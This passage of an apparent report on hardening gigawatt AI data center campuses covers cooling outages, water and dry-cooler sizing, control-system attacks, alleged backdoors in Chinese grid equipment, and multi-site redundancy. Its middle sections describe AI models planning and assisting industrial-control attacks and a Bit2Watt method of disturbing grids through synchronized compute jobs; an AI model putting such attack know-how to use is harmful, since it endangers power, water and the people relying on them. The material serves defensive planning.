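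CME's data center never lost power. *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025) described its cooling system as N+2, meaning it had two more units than the full load required. The spares didn't help because the same mistake affected the whole system. In a Bloomberg article carried by Carrier Management (2025), industry executives blamed old technology and a lack of automatic controls that could override human errors. A new AI campus should have better controls, but it will have much less time to react than CME's data center did.

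Google's outage in the Netherlands in July 2026 began with a fault on the public grid. A backup power system failed to take over part of the load, and the chiller controller went offline, which stopped the water pumps and kept them from restarting. According to Google Cloud (2026), a redundant source was unavailable because of construction work. The halls heated to 44°C. Some machines shut down, and engineers switched off the others they could reach. w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes.

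At Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, one broken battery-backup unit led to the shutdown of every chiller and water pump. The laboratory's slides (2025) state that the computers restarted once power and cooling were back. In May 2026 a cooling failure at an Amazon data center in Virginia cut power to some of its computers for several hours. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had problems for about seven hours. A month later, chillers at a British hospital's data center failed during record heat, and the hospital had to postpone some appointments, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026).

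None of these failures was an attack. They are good evidence that a single mistake, or the failure of one controller or power supply, can stop undamaged cooling equipment, and that operators can usually recover from this within a day. We can infer little from them about how long a campus would take to recover if an attack wrecked the equipment.

### Storing cold water for the first ten minutes

Chillers take several minutes to return to full output after a power failure. In one model, described in ACHR News' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off*, the first generator is running after 10 seconds and all the chillers are switched on again after 45 seconds. But the chillers need seven and a half minutes to reach full output, and water at the right temperature takes another minute to reach the cooling units.

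A tank of cold water can cover this gap. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes the engineering firm Cundall's simulations of a power failure. Without stored water or battery-backed pumps, temperatures passed the recommended limits within seconds. Batteries for the pumps and fans helped somewhat, but stored water helped most. Cundall sells this kind of modeling, but it also checked its simulated tank temperatures against a live test, and the two matched to within 0.2°C.

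Stored water can also keep chillers from shutting down again after they restart. Wild reports that in Sydney the water returning to the chillers became so hot that it raised the pressure in the evaporators, where the refrigerant boils, and the chillers shut down again within minutes of restarting. A site with dry coolers and no chillers avoids this problem, because it only has to restart fans and pumps.

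To cool a 1 GW campus for the full eight and a half minutes, the tanks would need about 6,100 cubic meters of water that could warm by 20°C. One tank 20 meters wide and 20 meters tall would hold that much, but several smaller tanks beside the halls would be safer. They could stand indoors or underground, since they don't need outside air.

### How much water does a gigawatt need?

Over longer periods, the amount of water needed depends on whether it warms up or evaporates. A kilogram of water absorbs about 84 kilojoules when it warms by 20°C and about 2,450 kilojoules, or 29 times as much, when it evaporates. The table shows how much water each method needs to absorb 1 GW.

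| Time | Water warmed by 20°C (m³) | Water evaporated (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 minutes | 6,100 | 210 |
| 1 hour | 43,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 day | 1.03 million | 35,000 |
| 30 days | 31 million | 1.06 million |

A water tank that absorbs the first hour's heat is realistic. Absorbing a day's heat would take a million cubic meters of water, or about 410 Olympic swimming pools. If excavation cost $300 per cubic meter, a rock cavern that size would cost around $300 million, or 1% of the cost of a $30 billion campus. That is a lot to pay for a single day of cooling, especially as the operator would have to cool the water again before it could be used during another attack.

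The same million cubic meters of water would supply cooling towers for about four weeks and would fit in an open pond 10 meters deep and 320 meters on each side. A pond is difficult to destroy and the water doesn't have to be drinkable, but the towers would still be exposed.

Real towers can use more or less than 35,000 cubic meters a day. NVIDIA's figure for conventional systems, 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year, works out to about 27,000 cubic meters a day for 1 GW. Zhang and colleagues estimate 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, or about 9,000 to 63,000 cubic meters a day for 1 GW of IT power. In cold weather, a tower uses less water because it sheds some heat by warming the air. Hot, dry air increases evaporation, and so do chillers, because their compressors add heat that the tower must remove.

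This much water would be a noticeable share of most cities' supply. Zhang and colleagues note that Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons in 2021, 29% of the city's water. A gigawatt of evaporative cooling would need more than nine times as much. A campus that depends on one city main also depends on the city's pumps and treatment works, so its operator would want a second source or a pond that held at least several days' supply.

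Many coolers can run without water in cool weather and spray it only when it is hot. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, spraying only once the outdoor temperature reached 20°C cut median water use by about 70%. At that rate, a pond that would last four weeks with constant spraying might last three months.

### Can the sea, groundwater or rock take the heat?

Deep seawater is the most promising protected heat sink for a gigawatt campus. A rock tunnel can bring in cold water from far below the surface, and a heat exchanger can keep the salt out of the building's pipes. The Norwegian underground data centers Lefdal and Green Mountain use fjord water. Google's data center at Hamina in Finland takes seawater through a tunnel built for a paper mill.

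Absorbing 1 GW of heat takes about 12 cubic meters of water a second if the water warms by 20°C, or 24 if it warms by 10°C. Environmental rules may require the smaller rise, because warm water can harm marine life. These flows are large, but a 1 GW nuclear plant on the coast puts about twice as much heat into the sea. Green Mountain's site at Rennesøy, at about 25 MW, needs a fortieth of the campus's flow.

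The pumps use less power if the campus is close to sea level. Raising 12 cubic meters a second by 20 meters takes about 3 MW with ordinary pumps, while raising it by 100 meters takes about 15 MW. Several intakes are better than one because sea life, as well as an attack, can put an intake out of service. In August 2025, jellyfish clogged the filters at the Gravelines nuclear plant in France and shut down four reactors. Most sites where companies want to build AI campuses are far from a coast with cold, deep water, so few campuses can use this method.

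Groundwater suits cooling towers better than direct cooling. If a good well yields 50 to 100 liters a second, five to nine wells could supply the 35,000 cubic meters a day that the towers evaporate. Direct cooling, which Lefdal does with fjord water, would take 120 to 240 wells, plus more to return the warm water underground, where it would gradually heat the aquifer. Even the smaller amount may be hard to get. Zhang and colleagues note that about 70% of the world's major aquifers are in long-term decline.

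Solid rock can hold a great deal of heat but absorbs it too slowly. If flowing water or air holds the surface of a rock wall a fixed number of degrees above the rock's original temperature, the heat that the rock absorbs falls with time:

heat absorbed (W/m²) = conductivity × temperature difference ÷ √(π × diffusivity × time)

Granite has a thermal conductivity of about 3 watts per meter per degree and a thermal diffusivity of about 1.4 millionths of a square meter per second. If water 20°C warmer than the rock flows along a granite wall, each square meter absorbs about 100 watts after a day and 18 watts after a month. Absorbing a gigawatt of heat would take 10 square kilometers of wall after a day and 56 after a month. The whole floor of Lefdal covers about 0.12 square kilometers.

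Military bunkers can rely on stored water and rock for cooling because they produce much less heat than AI data centers. The American command bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado has water reservoirs cut into the rock. Five million gallons of water (about 19,000 cubic meters) could absorb the heat from a 10 MW bunker for almost two days before warming by 20°C. With a gigawatt campus, the same water would warm that much in 26 minutes. Even a small bunker may need to release its heat to outside air in normal times, as does Pionen, a Stockholm bunker that now houses a data center of about 1.5 MW.

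### Spreading out the dry coolers

Most gigawatt campuses will have to release their heat into the air. Dry coolers don't depend on the water supply, but they need far more air than cooling towers do. If the air warms by 10°C, the airflow formula for transformer shelters gives about 83,000 cubic meters a second for a gigawatt of heat, roughly 50 times what a gigawatt of gas turbines takes in. At 3 meters a second, the air inlets would cover around 28,000 square meters, the area of four soccer fields, and the outlets would need about the same. Steel mesh or netting could stop some small drones without blocking much air. A concrete roof over the whole plant would be extremely difficult to ventilate.

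Dry cooling can use more electricity than evaporative cooling, particularly where hot weather forces the chillers to run, but the difference shrinks with warmer coolant. Across all the climates and coolant temperatures that Zhang and colleagues simulated, dry systems used slightly less energy than evaporative ones about three-quarters of the time. That result assumes the evaporative systems run their spray pumps constantly. Warmer chips also leak more current and draw more power, so the coolant temperature that minimizes cooling energy may not minimize the campus's total energy use.

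The industry is already moving away from water. CyrusOne reports that 79% of its capacity uses only air-cooled chillers, though these put both fans and compressors outdoors.

Adding spare coolers is easier than armoring them. If each dry cooler can release 2 MW of heat, a 1 GW campus needs 500 of them. Losing one removes 0.2% of the cooling capacity, whereas losing one of the campus's five transformers removes 20% of the transformer capacity. Fifty spare coolers would provide a 10% reserve. At $1 million per megawatt, a generous guess, they would cost $100 million, or about 0.3% of the cost of the campus.

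The weather provides a further reserve for free. A dry cooler's capacity is roughly proportional to the difference between the temperature of the water entering it and that of the outside air. Suppose the designer chooses enough coolers to handle 55°C water on a 40°C day. In cooler weather the campus needs fewer of them:

| Outside air (°C) | Share of the coolers needed at full load |
|---|---|
| 40 | 100% |
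| 30 | 60% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 0 | 27% |

On a 20°C day, the campus could lose more than half its dry coolers and keep all its computers running if the remaining coolers could handle the full water flow. That requires pumps and pipes with spare capacity, and valves that quickly isolate damaged sections so that the loop doesn't drain.

If the loss is larger, the operator can reduce the load. A campus with 60% of its heat rejection left can run at about 60% of its power, either by switching off some racks or by lowering the power limit on every chip. Chips usually do more work per unit of electricity at a lower power limit, so lowering the limit may reduce computing by less than 40%. However, some training jobs need all their chips at once and would have to slow down or restart on fewer chips.

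A common water loop lets every hall share the spare pumps and coolers, but one mistake can affect them all. Separate loops for each hall, with their own pumps, power and controls, would have limited a failure like CME's to part of the building. Normally closed valves between the loops would still let one hall borrow cooling from another. Like the breakers between separate power islands, these valves have to isolate the two loops quickly when something goes wrong in one of them.

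### Is cooling the easier problem?

Cooling equipment is much quicker to replace than large transformers, for which the average wait in the United States is still about 128 weeks. The construction consultancy Linesight reports in *Supply chain* (2026) that waits for most cooling equipment in the United States and Canada are about 26 to 40 weeks, compared with 100 to 105 weeks for large generators. It also found modest signs of improvement in cooling equipment worldwide.

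In a presentation, the Uptime Institute (2023), which surveys data center operators, singled out cooling units as especially hard to replace. Linesight now considers the market for these units tight but stable, and attributes the worst delays to electrical equipment. Its figures don't cover dry coolers separately, but these are simpler than chillers and should not take longer to build.

Losing dry coolers would interrupt much less computing than losing transformers, because replacements arrive sooner. If an attack destroyed a fifth of the dry coolers on a campus with no spares, and the weather stayed at its hottest throughout the 33-week wait for new ones, the campus would lose the equivalent of 6.6 weeks of its full output. If the attack destroyed two of the five transformers instead, the campus would wait 128 weeks and lose the equivalent of 18.6 weeks of output. In ordinary weather the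 cooling loss could be close to zero, while the transformer loss would be the same all year round.

These estimates are less reliable for an attack that destroys most of the plant. Published lead times are for typical orders, and a factory might need much longer to build 500 coolers at once. But the campus could restart in stages, with each 2 MW cooler restoring 2 MW of computing as it arrived. Rented chillers could also replace some of the lost cooling, as they did on a small scale for CME.

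Cooling is harder to protect than transformers. The equipment can't go behind solid walls unless the campus can use the sea or a similar body of water. In most places, the best defense is to spread the coolers around the campus so that one explosion or fire can reach only a few of them. Operators also have far less time to act when cooling fails. An N+1 transformer yard can lose a unit without affecting the computers, but a fault that stops every pump can shut down the halls in seconds. An owner can reduce this problem fairly cheaply with cold-water tanks, battery-backed pumps and separate controls for each hall.

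## Can software or tampered parts defeat physical protection?

Software can stop equipment that drones cannot reach. Even a concrete shelter or buried substation needs control cables through its walls, and an attacker who can send false commands along those cables can shut down the equipment inside. Tests and real intrusions support this. There is much weaker evidence that Chinese manufacturers have hidden remote access in transformers and other power equipment.

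### What the controls do

Sensors around a campus measure voltage, current, temperature and pressure. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers compare the readings with their settings and send signals to motors, valves and breakers. Staff in a control room watch the readings and change the settings through supervisory software.

On a generator, one controller adjusts the fuel and another adjusts the voltage. In switchgear, protective relays open the breakers automatically, and operators can open them by command. Controllers also run the pumps, fans and chillers. A transformer's core and windings work without software, but many transformers now have electronics attached. *Written Testimony of Patrick C. Miller* (2025), given to a US congressional commission, lists tap changers and oil-monitoring sensors among these electronics.

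A false command that only switches a machine off may stop it for a few hours, but one that breaks it could put it out of service for years. In 2007, in a US government experiment called Aurora, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 2.25 MW diesel generator using only commands. Nobody was defending the generator, and utilities can now install relays that block the operation the researchers used. Aurora therefore proved that commands can break heavy machinery, but not that this is easy to do at a well-run site.

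Commands can also break cooling equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that commands alone destroyed a refrigeration plant's compressors, and describes the need to understand the plant as the main barrier to such attacks.

### Is AI lowering that barrier?

AI systems can now supply some of that knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out attacks on simulated networks, including a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Companies have released stronger models since that test in spring 2026, so the success rate is probably out of date.

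The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial systems and asked them to plan attacks. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), three of the models produced working plans in about 90% of attempts. Three models that Frenos considered the most advanced succeeded only 18 to 32% of the time. Safety training may have made them refuse, but outsiders can't check because Frenos didn't name the models. The models also only wrote plans, and a real attacker would have to get into the network and carry the plan out.

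Real attacks have so far done less damage than these scores might suggest. Cyberattacks hit water utilities in at least 12 American states in July, according to *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns* (Greig, 2026). *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers used an AI-generated script against a device common to many of these systems. Some towns had changes in water pressure and were advised to boil water as a precaution. The same article cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, without affecting the wider supply.

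The security company Dragos describes an intrusion at a Mexican water utility as the first documented AI-assisted attack on an industrial control environment. According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the AI found and targeted the control systems on its own, which does not mean it took them over. Help Net Security reports that in another campaign, which US agencies attribute to a group they believe has links to Iran, intruders falsified the data on operators' screens. Staff at a data center campus would therefore need some gauges that don't depend on the control network.

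### Why identical backups fail together

Software is especially prone to common-mode failures, in which one cause disables the main unit and its backups together. Controllers running the same program have the same flaws, however far apart they are, whereas transformers of the same design age differently.

Nuclear engineers estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, in which beta (β) is the share of failures that hit every unit at once. If each of n units fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

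P(all fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The table assumes that each controller has a 1% chance of failing in a year.

| Identical controllers | All fail, no shared causes | All fail, 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

If even a tenth of failures are shared between controllers, the third controller adds almost nothing. In a deliberate attack on a software flaw, beta (the shared fraction of failures) is close to one, so the second controller also adds little.

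Shared settings can take many data centers off the grid at once even without an attacker, as they did in July 2024, when 1,500 MW of data centers in Virginia disconnected together.

Buying from different suppliers reduces beta. If all five transformers at the 1 GW campus in the earlier example use identical relays, a single flaw could disconnect all of them. Suppose instead that three use one maker's relays and two use another's. If a flaw in the first maker's relays disconnects three transformers, the remaining two can carry 570 MW. If a flaw in the second maker's relays disconnects two, the remaining three can carry 855 MW.

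Buying from two suppliers has a disadvantage, because an attacker then has two products in which to find a usable flaw. If each product has a 2% chance of containing one, a campus with one supplier has a 2% chance of losing its whole supply. With two suppliers that chance falls to 0.04%, but the chance of losing part of the supply is 3.9%. Most owners should accept that trade, provided the two products don't share a chip or software.

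An owner can vary the electronics attached to transformers and still use one design for the steel and copper throughout a campus, so that any spare fits. Standardizing the steel and copper matters because they take years to replace.

### Can the computers disturb the grid?

An attacker may not need access to the power controls. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) studies a customer who rents AI chips in a shared data center and tries to do harm by running permitted computing jobs that make the chips' power use rise and fall together very quickly. Ordinary training also causes power swings, but they are slower and unintentional.

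The study, from Zhejiang University in China, mainly measured harmonic distortion and the damping ratio. Harmonic distortion is unwanted current at multiples of the grid's normal frequency, which heats equipment without doing useful work. The damping ratio shows whether an oscillation dies away (a positive value) or grows (a negative value).

| Type of test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 MW local grid with 1,000 chips; 90% of supply from solar panels and similar sources | Distortion of 46.8%, against a guideline of 13%; damping ratio of −0.27 |
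| Simulation | European transmission network; initial disturbance equal to 2% of the load | Failures spread until about 81% of the load had lost power |
| Hardware | 8 kW bench with six chips, a solar inverter and a UPS | Voltage ripple inside the UPS rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit |

The bench test shows that the disturbance can travel from the chips to the backup power equipment (UPS). The computers' own power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation, but the UPS turned some of it into slower variation that reached the UPS's input. The researchers did not attack a working data center, break any equipment or cause a blackout. A gigawatt campus is 125,000 times the size of their bench, and the large effects appeared only in simulations that assumed closely synchronized chips.

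The simulated attacker also controlled a lot of hardware. If each chip drew 700 watts, 1,000 chips would make up 70% of the load on a 1 MW grid. In the European case, 2% of the European Union's average demand would be about 6 GW, nearly five times the peak of today's largest campus. A campus that trains only its owner's models has no outside customers, so an attacker there would need an insider or control of the software that schedules jobs.

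The mechanism is plausible. Song and colleagues explain that periodic computing can amplify a weakly damped oscillation in the grid or the data center. An off-grid campus that relies heavily on solar power and batteries comes closest to the study's conditions, although its grid-forming inverters may behave differently from the study's grid-following ones. A second power feed would not help much, because both feeds normally have the same design.

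Ji and colleagues recommend watching for suspicious jobs and adding batteries, supercapacitors and filters. In their tests, dedicated electrical sensors detected the attack much better than routine monitoring did. Since a large training site already needs batteries to smooth ordinary swings in its power demand, the extra cost could be small.

### Do Chinese-made parts contain hidden access?

In the best-known case, the Western Area Power Administration, a US government utility, ordered a 227-tonne transformer made by the Chinese company JiangSu HuaPeng for a substation in Colorado. When it arrived in 2019, the utility sent it to Sandia National Laboratories instead, as Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer* describes. The government has published no findings.

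The allegation came later, in a 2021 interview, when Latham Saddler, a former White House intelligence official, said that the laboratory had found added hardware. According to *Chinese Transformer Complaint Filed with U.S. Government*, by the advocacy group Secure the Grid, he said the hardware would have let someone in China switch the transformer off. Industrial Cyber's *Chinese transformers in critical electric sector confirmed by two US administrations* repeats the claim but is based on the same interview.

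JiangSu HuaPeng's North American representative, Jim Cai, had already denied that its equipment contained a backdoor (a hidden means of access). In 2020 Robert Lee, head of the security company Dragos, and colleagues at the SANS Institute gave an earlier version of the claim a credibility score of zero because its author offered no evidence. Alrich (2020) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people with limited knowledge of the case suspected tampering but did not know whether Sandia had found any.

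Saddler's claim remains unproven. His former position gives it some weight, and a government might keep such a discovery secret, but nobody has published a photograph, a test result or a part number in the five years since. Miller estimates that 10 to 15% of the high-voltage transformers in the United States came directly from China, and there is no public record of an order to remove the company's other units.

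Inverters have been investigated more openly. In May 2025, Reuters cited two anonymous sources who said inspectors had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and one said the same of some batteries. Security writer Schneier called it "a weird story" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*. US national laboratories then examined about 30 Chinese-made inverters and found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Two inverters communicated in ways their documents did not describe, which the laboratories judged unintentional.

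Reuters reports that the Energy Department shared the analysis with some companies but did not release it. The result suggests that hidden radios are not common, but it can't rule out rare ones. Even if the laboratories had chosen 30 inverters at random and could detect any tampering, finding none would still be consistent with tampering in up to about 10% of inverters. The search for wireless functions also doesn't show whether the manufacturer could send a harmful software update.

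The government restricted the equipment anyway. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission added new foreign-made inverters to its list of security threats, as Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*. On 26 August President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) warns that such equipment "might have digital backdoors" but cites no case of one.

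China's embassy in Washington objected to the planned inverter ban as an "overstretching of the concept of national security" (Ma, 2026, *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*). In China's state-run Global Times, *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs* (Chi, 2026) quotes analysts who see the August order as protectionism. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but it is right that the order and the inverter analysis are at odds.

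*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that China makes key data center components and could compromise many of them. This warning is based partly on interviews and is a judgment about what China could do, not a record of tampering. The documented intrusions have come through networks. Miller reports that the Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon stayed inside a small Massachusetts utility for more than 300 days without disrupting its operations. An owner who bought only American equipment would still have to defend against network intrusions.

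### What the defenses cost

Manual operation is the simplest defense for equipment that changes slowly. Miller suggests using only manual control for critical transformers. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, or roughly $1 million a year at $200,000 each. Ten posts would cost $10 million a year, 0.03% of the price of a $30 billion campus. People are too slow to balance a power system disconnected from the grid or to save chips when coolant stops flowing, so those systems need automatic safety devices wired separately from the main controls.

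Separate networks keep an intruder in the office computers from reaching the pumps and breakers. Some sites add a one-way link that lets readings out but no commands in. Technicians then have to travel to the site for maintenance and install updates by hand, which slows repairs. Separation is weak protection against an insider or a part that was altered before it arrived. It also doesn't stop a Bit2Watt attack, because the disturbance travels through the power cables.

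Inspection is more practical for small electronics than for large machines. A laboratory can take apart a sample of controllers, and the owner can check every software update against a verified copy before installing it. But a substation loses the use of any transformer sent to a laboratory. After diverting the Chinese transformer, the Western Area Power Administration signed a $6.1 million contract for a replacement and two other pieces of equipment.

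Refusing all updates would leave known flaws in place. When the Federal Communications Commission restricted foreign inverters, it let already approved models receive updates until at least January 2029, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Requiring domestic production adds the most delay. Because the United States imports most of its large power transformers, a campus that insists on an American one could wait even longer than the average buyer. Domestic batteries may be even harder to get. Miller cites a 2022 study that found critical Chinese components in more than 90% of large American grid batteries, the kind an off-grid campus needs. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Fulcher (2025), US lawmakers argue that America and its allies can supply plenty of inverters and other critical grid equipment. That may be true of inverters, but years-long waits for transformers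 suggest it isn't true of all critical grid equipment.

The August order bans a purchase of foreign equipment only after the Energy Department determines that it involves a covered foreign supplier and poses a serious risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another law firm, McGuireWoods (2026), notes that the order covers some UPS systems, which makes it relevant to data centers, and that the detailed rules are due by 24 December.

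Industry groups support the ban's aim but want rules based on what a part can do instead of where it comes from (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). Manufacturers also said it can be hard to tell where software comes from (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*).

A rule based on function would suit a gigawatt campus. Its owner could buy the tank, core and windings from whichever trustworthy factory delivers first, then fit relays and tap-changer controls from suppliers whose software it can inspect. This would require extra engineering and testing but take far less time than waiting for a wholly domestic transformer.

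## Can several sites replace one protected site?

Several ordinary sites can mostly replace one heavily protected site if they don't all depend on the same power line, pipeline or fiber route. Keeping full output after losing a site is expensive, because it takes spare chips as well as spare power equipment. Accepting some loss of output is much cheaper and suits a lot of AI work.

### How much spare capacity does it take?

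Suppose a company needs 1 GW and divides it equally among k sites. If one site fails, the other k − 1 have to carry the whole load, so each needs a capacity of 1 GW ÷ (k − 1). Together the k sites then have k ÷ (k − 1) GW, which is more than the company needs by:

spare capacity = k ÷ (k − 1) − 1 = 1 ÷ (k − 1)

The table uses the earlier figure of $30 billion for a 1 GW campus.

| Sites | Capacity of each (MW) | Spare capacity | Cost of the spare | Output lost if one site fails and there is no spare |
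|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 100% | $30 billion | 50% |
| 3 | 500 | 50% | $15 billion | 33% |
| 5 | 250 | 25% | $7.5 billion | 20% |
| 10 | 111 | 11% | $3.3 billion | 10% |

Amazon gives its cloud customers the same advice on a small scale. In an example from AWS's *Zonal services*, a customer who needs six servers and uses three zones should run nine, three in each.

With k sites, surviving the loss of two at once takes spare capacity of 2 ÷ (k − 2), which is 67% for five sites and 200% for three. An owner worried about war should consider planning for losing two, since the March strikes hit two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE.

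Spare capacity is hard to justify as insurance alone. A 1 GW campus has roughly $20 billion of servers and network equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, it loses about $4 billion in value a year. If the same equipment is split equally across five sites with no spare, a year-long outage at one site takes away a fifth of the company's computing, worth about $0.8 billion. Five years of downtime at that site would waste $4 billion, about half the cost of the spare capacity. A spare therefore makes sense mainly for services whose interruption would do far more harm than the loss in value of the idle hardware.

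In practice, a company would use the extra chips for less urgent work and pause that work in an emergency. The ride-hailing company Uber does this with its ordinary servers. It used to run two regions, each able to handle all of its traffic. According to *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026), it now runs less important services on its emergency capacity and stops them when a region fails. This cut its total capacity from 2 times what it needs to 1.3 times, with 99.97% availability.

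An AI company with five sites and no spare capacity could keep all its urgent work going after losing one, as long as at least a fifth of its work can wait. It would have to test this in advance. Uber fixed more than 4,000 unsafe dependencies between its services to make sure the critical services kept working when the others stopped.

### Moving users to another region

Answering users' requests is the easiest AI work to move. Each request is separate, so any site with a copy of the model and enough free chips can take it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, and a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) can copy it in under three minutes. Users would hardly notice the distance, because 1,000 km of fiber adds only about 10 milliseconds to a round trip.

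Users' files and conversations need more care, because they change constantly and the second site has to receive each change before the first site fails. Amazon's customers in the Gulf resumed work in other regions only if they had backups or could still reach their data.

The second site also needs free chips when the first one fails. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends designs that keep working when something they depend on fails. Renting more servers after a failure is cheaper than keeping spares, but after a regional disaster many other customers would want the same servers.

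### Training across distant sites

A training run is harder to move. Its checkpoint includes the model and the running averages that guide each update, which take roughly 14 bytes per parameter in total. For a trillion parameters, that is 14 terabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a 100 Gbps link. A company that stores its checkpoints only on the campus could lose both the run and its backup in one fire. The run can resume from a recent copy stored elsewhere, but only at a site with enough free chips.

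The alternative is to spread the run over several sites from the start. In data parallelism, the usual method, each site has a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the training data. The sites then exchange gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each parameter, and all apply the same average. Every chip needs the result, so one slow link can leave them all idle, as Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains. One exchange takes roughly:

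time = size of the gradients ÷ bandwidth + distance × 5 microseconds per km

Bandwidth matters much more than distance when several sites train one model. The gradients of a trillion-parameter model come to about 16 trillion bits, which would take 53 minutes to send over a 5 Gbps link and 0.16 seconds over a 100,000 Gbps link.

The table compares a 2025 test by NVIDIA with a run in Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), from Google DeepMind. It also includes INTELLECT-1, a model that *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) describes, and a 2025 design study, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

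| Run | Sites and distance | Scale | Link | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, real | 2 sites, about 1,000 km apart | 340 billion parameters, 3,072 chips | 21 ms round trip | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Douillard, real | 4 US regions | 12 billion parameters | 2–5 Gbps | Over 20 times as fast as conventional methods |
| INTELLECT-1, real | 5 countries | 10 billion parameters, up to 112 chips | Long-distance networks | No comparable figure |
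| Epoch AI, on paper | 23 sites, 4,800 km of fiber | 72 trillion parameters, 10 GW | 6 million Gbps | At least 95% |

NVIDIA's test is the best public evidence that a training run can span 1,000 km with little loss of efficiency. The software first adds up the gradients inside each site, so less data has to cross the long link. It then sends them in chunks while the chips are computing. But the test used 3,072 chips, which draw about 4 or 5 MW with their servers, less than a hundredth of the power of a gigawatt campus. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the chips and networks that such runs need.

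Training across several sites works less well when the sites are far apart or the bandwidth between them is scarce. Delays over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce how much of the time chips spend computing, according to *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026). Scarce bandwidth can slow training even more. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) reports that training can take up to 24 times as long when a company splits a model's layers between regions.

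Epoch AI's design avoids this by giving each link 30 times the bandwidth of a large transatlantic cable. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds and each training step about 4.8 seconds, so the run would be at most 5% slower. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, so a company that could afford the data centers could probably afford to link them. Nobody has tested a network like this.

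Leading AI companies already train models across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind used several data centers for its first Gemini model. Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to get more land and power than one place could offer. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and Microsoft has not published how efficiently they work together. A company that uses every site at full capacity for one job has no spare capacity, so losing a site slows the job.

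### What happens to a run when a site disappears?

With ordinary data parallelism, losing a site stops the whole run until engineers restart it on the remaining chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets training continue. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and regularly sends pieces of it to a central synchronizer, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or missing groups.

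The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional method that could drop failed chips and carry on. The finished models scored about the same on standard tests. In the announcement, Douillard compares the 88% with 27%, which matches the paper's result for a method that can't drop failed chips, so 58% is the fairer comparison.

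In other tests, entire groups failed, training continued without them, and they rejoined when they recovered. This is similar to losing a site, except that a destroyed campus would not recover. The models in the paper had at most 9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method works for the largest models. The method also makes all the groups depend on the synchronizer, so its owner would want a standby copy at another site.

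Some newer kinds of training are easier to divide among sites. Epoch AI notes that much of the computing now goes into generating synthetic data and into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many separate attempts at a task. Sites can do this work while communicating much less.

### How one fire cut off part of Berlin

Early on 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to a bridge that carried power cables over a canal in southwest Berlin. The fire disabled five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables. About 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses lost power, according to the grid operator's account relayed in Senat von Berlin's *Stromausfall im Berliner Südwesten am 3. Januar 2026* (2026). Crews restored supply in stages and reconnected nearly everyone by the afternoon of 7 January.

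The grid operator had followed the German n-1 planning rule, which is the same idea as N+1. The rule doesn't require the cables to follow separate routes. They ran together on the bridge, so the fire reached the spare cables too (a common-mode failure).

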